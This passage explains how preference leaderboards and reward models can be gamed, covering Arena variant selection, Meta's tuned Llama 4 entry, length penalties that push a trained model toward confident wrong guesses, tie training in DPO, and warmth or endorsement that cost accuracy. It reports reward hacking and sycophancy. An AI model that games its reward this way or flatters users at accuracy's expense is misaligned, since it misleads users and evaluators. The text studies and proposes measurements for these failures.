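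Arena replied that all developers may test several variants and that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The Decoder reports that Arena also disputed that submitting several variants automatically gives an advantage.

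If a rating combines 1,000 votes from before the release with 2,000 new ones, the expected bias for the best of 27 variants falls from 22 points to about 7. Using only the new votes would remove the bias. But Arena's threshold lets a developer test exactly ten variants without the label, even though the best score is still about 1.5 standard errors too high on average.

New votes do not remove a model's real advantage in pleasing Arena's voters. Suppose 27 variants have true Arena strengths with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the random errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 11. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of about 23 points, and the best variant should score about 46 points above the average. About 35 of those points come from true strength on Arena and 11 from luck. The 35 points will remain after any number of new votes, but they are evidence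 only that Arena's visitors like the model, not that it is more accurate.

Arena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison objected that companies could still submit dozens of models and hide the weaker results, which rewards gaming and deprives the public of useful information.

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena, but users who tried the public model found it weaker than models ranked below it, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta had customised the Arena version for human preference. Surge prints that version's answer to a question about what time it was, which used bullet points, bold text and emoji but did not answer directly. No statistical correction could make the Arena score apply to the public model, because voters had judged a different model.

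Training data can have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9% but brought limited benefits on other tasks. Arena-Hard draws its prompts from Arena, so the added training data resembled the test. The gain is useful if a product's users write similar prompts, but it is weak evidence of general ability. Access to Arena data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%.

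### How correcting one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues warn in *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026) that if training penalises a known bias, the model may find another way to get a high score from the reward model. Surface features tend to occur together, so a penalty on one can push the model towards another.

An invented example shows how this can happen with length. A reward model scores two answers to a trivia question. One gives a careful answer with its doubts, and the other states a guess as fact. The developer subtracts a penalty from each score:

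corrected reward = reward model's score − λ · (tokens / 100)

| Answer | Tokens | Reward with λ = 0 | Reward with λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with doubts | 40 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Confident guess | 25 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

Without the penalty the careful answer wins. With it the confident guess wins, because expressing doubt takes extra words.

Lamparth and colleagues used this penalty in training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. They ran the training four times for each of three values of λ. The table compares the results with no penalty to those with the largest penalty.

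| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third row gives the chance that a correct answer carries more confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence did not help tell them apart. Neither accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU nor sycophancy changed by a statistically significant amount. With λ = 0, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the original model's levels, so the penalty caused the damage, rather than the rest of the training.

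It is less clear why accuracy fell. Lamparth and colleagues believe that training began to push the model toward confident answers instead of long ones. The model may also have lost accuracy because it had less room to work out an answer before giving it. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so other combinations may behave differently.

A penalty on length could also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to the kind of Reddit disputes that Cheng and colleagues used. Responses that endorsed the writer were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, since criticism usually needs an explanation. The effect did not appear in the GRPO experiment, but a developer who penalises length in advice should check for it.

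### What a fixed test cannot show

Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, for example by counting how often it picks the better of two. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can reliably show whether the correction worked. They classify the possible outcomes by what happens to the trained model.

| True quality | Other surface features stay the same | Another surface feature changes |
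|---|---|---|
| Improves | Successful correction | Improvement with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

In the proof, the reward model, the correction and the test set stay the same, and only the starting chat model changes. Every score on the test set is therefore identical across the four starting models, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. Yet one model leads to a successful correction, another to an improvement with a side effect, a third to a harmful substitution and the fourth to an overcorrection.

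The starting model matters because reinforcement learning adjusts the responses that the model already gives. In theory, the best possible result of training gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose a confident error earns 1 point more than a careful correct answer, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of the error by e², or about 7.4. A model that starts with 1% confident errors ends with about 7%, while one that starts with 30% ends with about 76%. The same reward model could be fairly safe for the first and ruinous for the second.

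The proof does not cover Arena or length-controlled AlpacaEval, because both evaluate responses that the trained model itself writes. Lamparth and colleagues point out that these tests still do not report changes in confidence, sycophancy and other features, so they cannot identify side effects.

A second proof shows that an evaluator can distinguish the outcomes by comparing responses from models trained with and without the correction, and measuring the responses' true quality and all the surface features of interest. Nobody can measure true quality directly for open-ended requests, so evaluators need substitutes such as accuracy on questions with known answers.

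Lamparth and colleagues illustrated the gap with a published method that adjusts rewards for length. Across five reward models, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But when the reward models picked the best of several new responses, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two others. In one case, accuracy on school mathematics dropped by 3.6 points.

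Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 papers that propose ways to reduce biases in preference training. Five show true quality falling in some setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Twelve others report better responses from the trained model but do not track enough other features to rule out a side effect. The remaining 13 do not measure the trained model's true quality. None of the 30 therefore proves that its method improved quality without side effects, but missing measurements do not show that a method failed.

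### Training on ties

A developer can teach the model that a surface feature should not matter, instead of subtracting a penalty. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) do this in *Selective Tie Learning* by adding ties to the DPO data. A tie is a pair of responses with the same substance and different surface features, such as a plain answer and a wordier version of it. Each response counts as the winner half the time.

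The loss for one tie is

−½ · [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

where m is the difference between the rewards that the model implicitly gives to the two responses, and σ is the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when m is zero. If the model favours the wordy version by 2, the loss is 1.13, so training pushes the two rewards together.

Moya and colleagues cite earlier theory that collecting more votes of the same kind cannot remove this type of bias, because the link between the surface feature and the votes remains in the data. Ties break that link. They also add to the cost of training, so Selective Tie Learning keeps only the most useful ones:

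1. Train a model with DPO on the original preference data.
2. Create a tie from each pair by changing the surface features of the preferred response.
3. Calculate m for every tie.
4. Keep the ties with the largest m in either direction and add them to the training data.

Training on a tie with m near zero changes the model very little, because the model already treats the two responses alike. In a simplified mathematical setting, Moya and colleagues prove that favoring ties with m far from zero gives the largest expected reduction in bias among rules that use only m. A version that requires more computation also estimates how each tie would change the model. In their experiments, which included large language models, carefully selected ties reduced the bias about as much as a larger number of randomly selected ones.

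Training on ties depends on changing the surface feature without changing the substance, which Bharadwaj and colleagues found difficult. If the wordier response also adds a useful fact, labeling the pair a tie trains the model to ignore that fact. Ties also address only the features that differ between the two responses, so a model trained on ties for length could still become overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues' measurements would therefore be needed here too.

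### Clarity and tone as real benefits

Users can have good reason to prefer a clearer or friendlier answer even when it is no more accurate. A clearer explanation helps someone who can now understand it the first time, and a frightened patient may take in more from a kind answer than from a blunt one. On this view, a developer who discounts every gain from presentation ignores part of what makes an assistant useful.

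Derner and colleagues' participants found the embassy more often with the friendly chatbot, although that chatbot also repeated directions. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, friendly wording had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and it did not significantly raise the quality ratings. Endorsing people's actions made them feel more right and less willing to make amends, even when the wording was neutral.

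Ibrahim and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, but they trained models on warm text, and the models then changed their verdicts on new questions. Cheng and colleagues reworded finished replies and kept the verdicts the same. A friendly answer can be accurate, but training a model to be friendly may make accurate answers less common.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that asking a model to be warm in its system prompt reduced accuracy less, and less consistently, than fine-tuning it to be warm. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might give, and rewarding accuracy alongside warmth. Whether either method would preserve both qualities is still unknown.

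### Measurements that separate the cases

The simplest check is to have experts mark both answers for errors and then calculate the win rate separately for each combination. In the earlier invented comparison, the refined model's 120 wins on 200 prompts might divide like this:

| Fact-checkers' verdict | Prompts | Refined model's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers correct | 144 | 86 | 60% |
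| Only the refined model's answer correct | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| Only the baseline's answer correct | 26 | 15 | 58% |
| Both answers wrong | 16 | 10 | 63% |

The first row suggests a real benefit because people preferred the refined answer when both were correct, perhaps because it was clearer or more complete. The third row is concerning because people chose the refined answer almost as often when it was the only one with an error. If they had noticed the errors, its win rate should have been much lower. That row has only 26 prompts and a margin of error of about 19 points, so a developer would need a larger sample of such cases.

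Other measurements can test for each of the remaining problems:

- **Warmth:** Ask the same factual questions in plain form, with a sad remark and with a wrong belief. If errors rise mainly in the last two, the model is giving up accuracy to please the user.
- **Sycophantic advice:** Use disputes with an independent verdict and count how often each model endorses the person at fault. High user ratings cannot settle this, because people rated such endorsements highly.
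- **Leaderboard tuning:** Collect fresh votes on the exact model that users will get, report how many variants the developer tried, and test the model on prompts from a different source.
- **Bias substitution:** Measure length, stated confidence, sycophancy and accuracy in responses from the trained model, before and after the correction. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating this with at least two different starting models.

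Developers can test clarity by giving each person one version of an answer and asking them to use it. If readers of the refined version answer more questions about the subject correctly, or finish a task with fewer mistakes, than readers of the original, the refined version is clearer. Advice takes longer to test. Developers could, for example, ask people a month later whether they settled the dispute they had asked about and whether they still think the advice was good.
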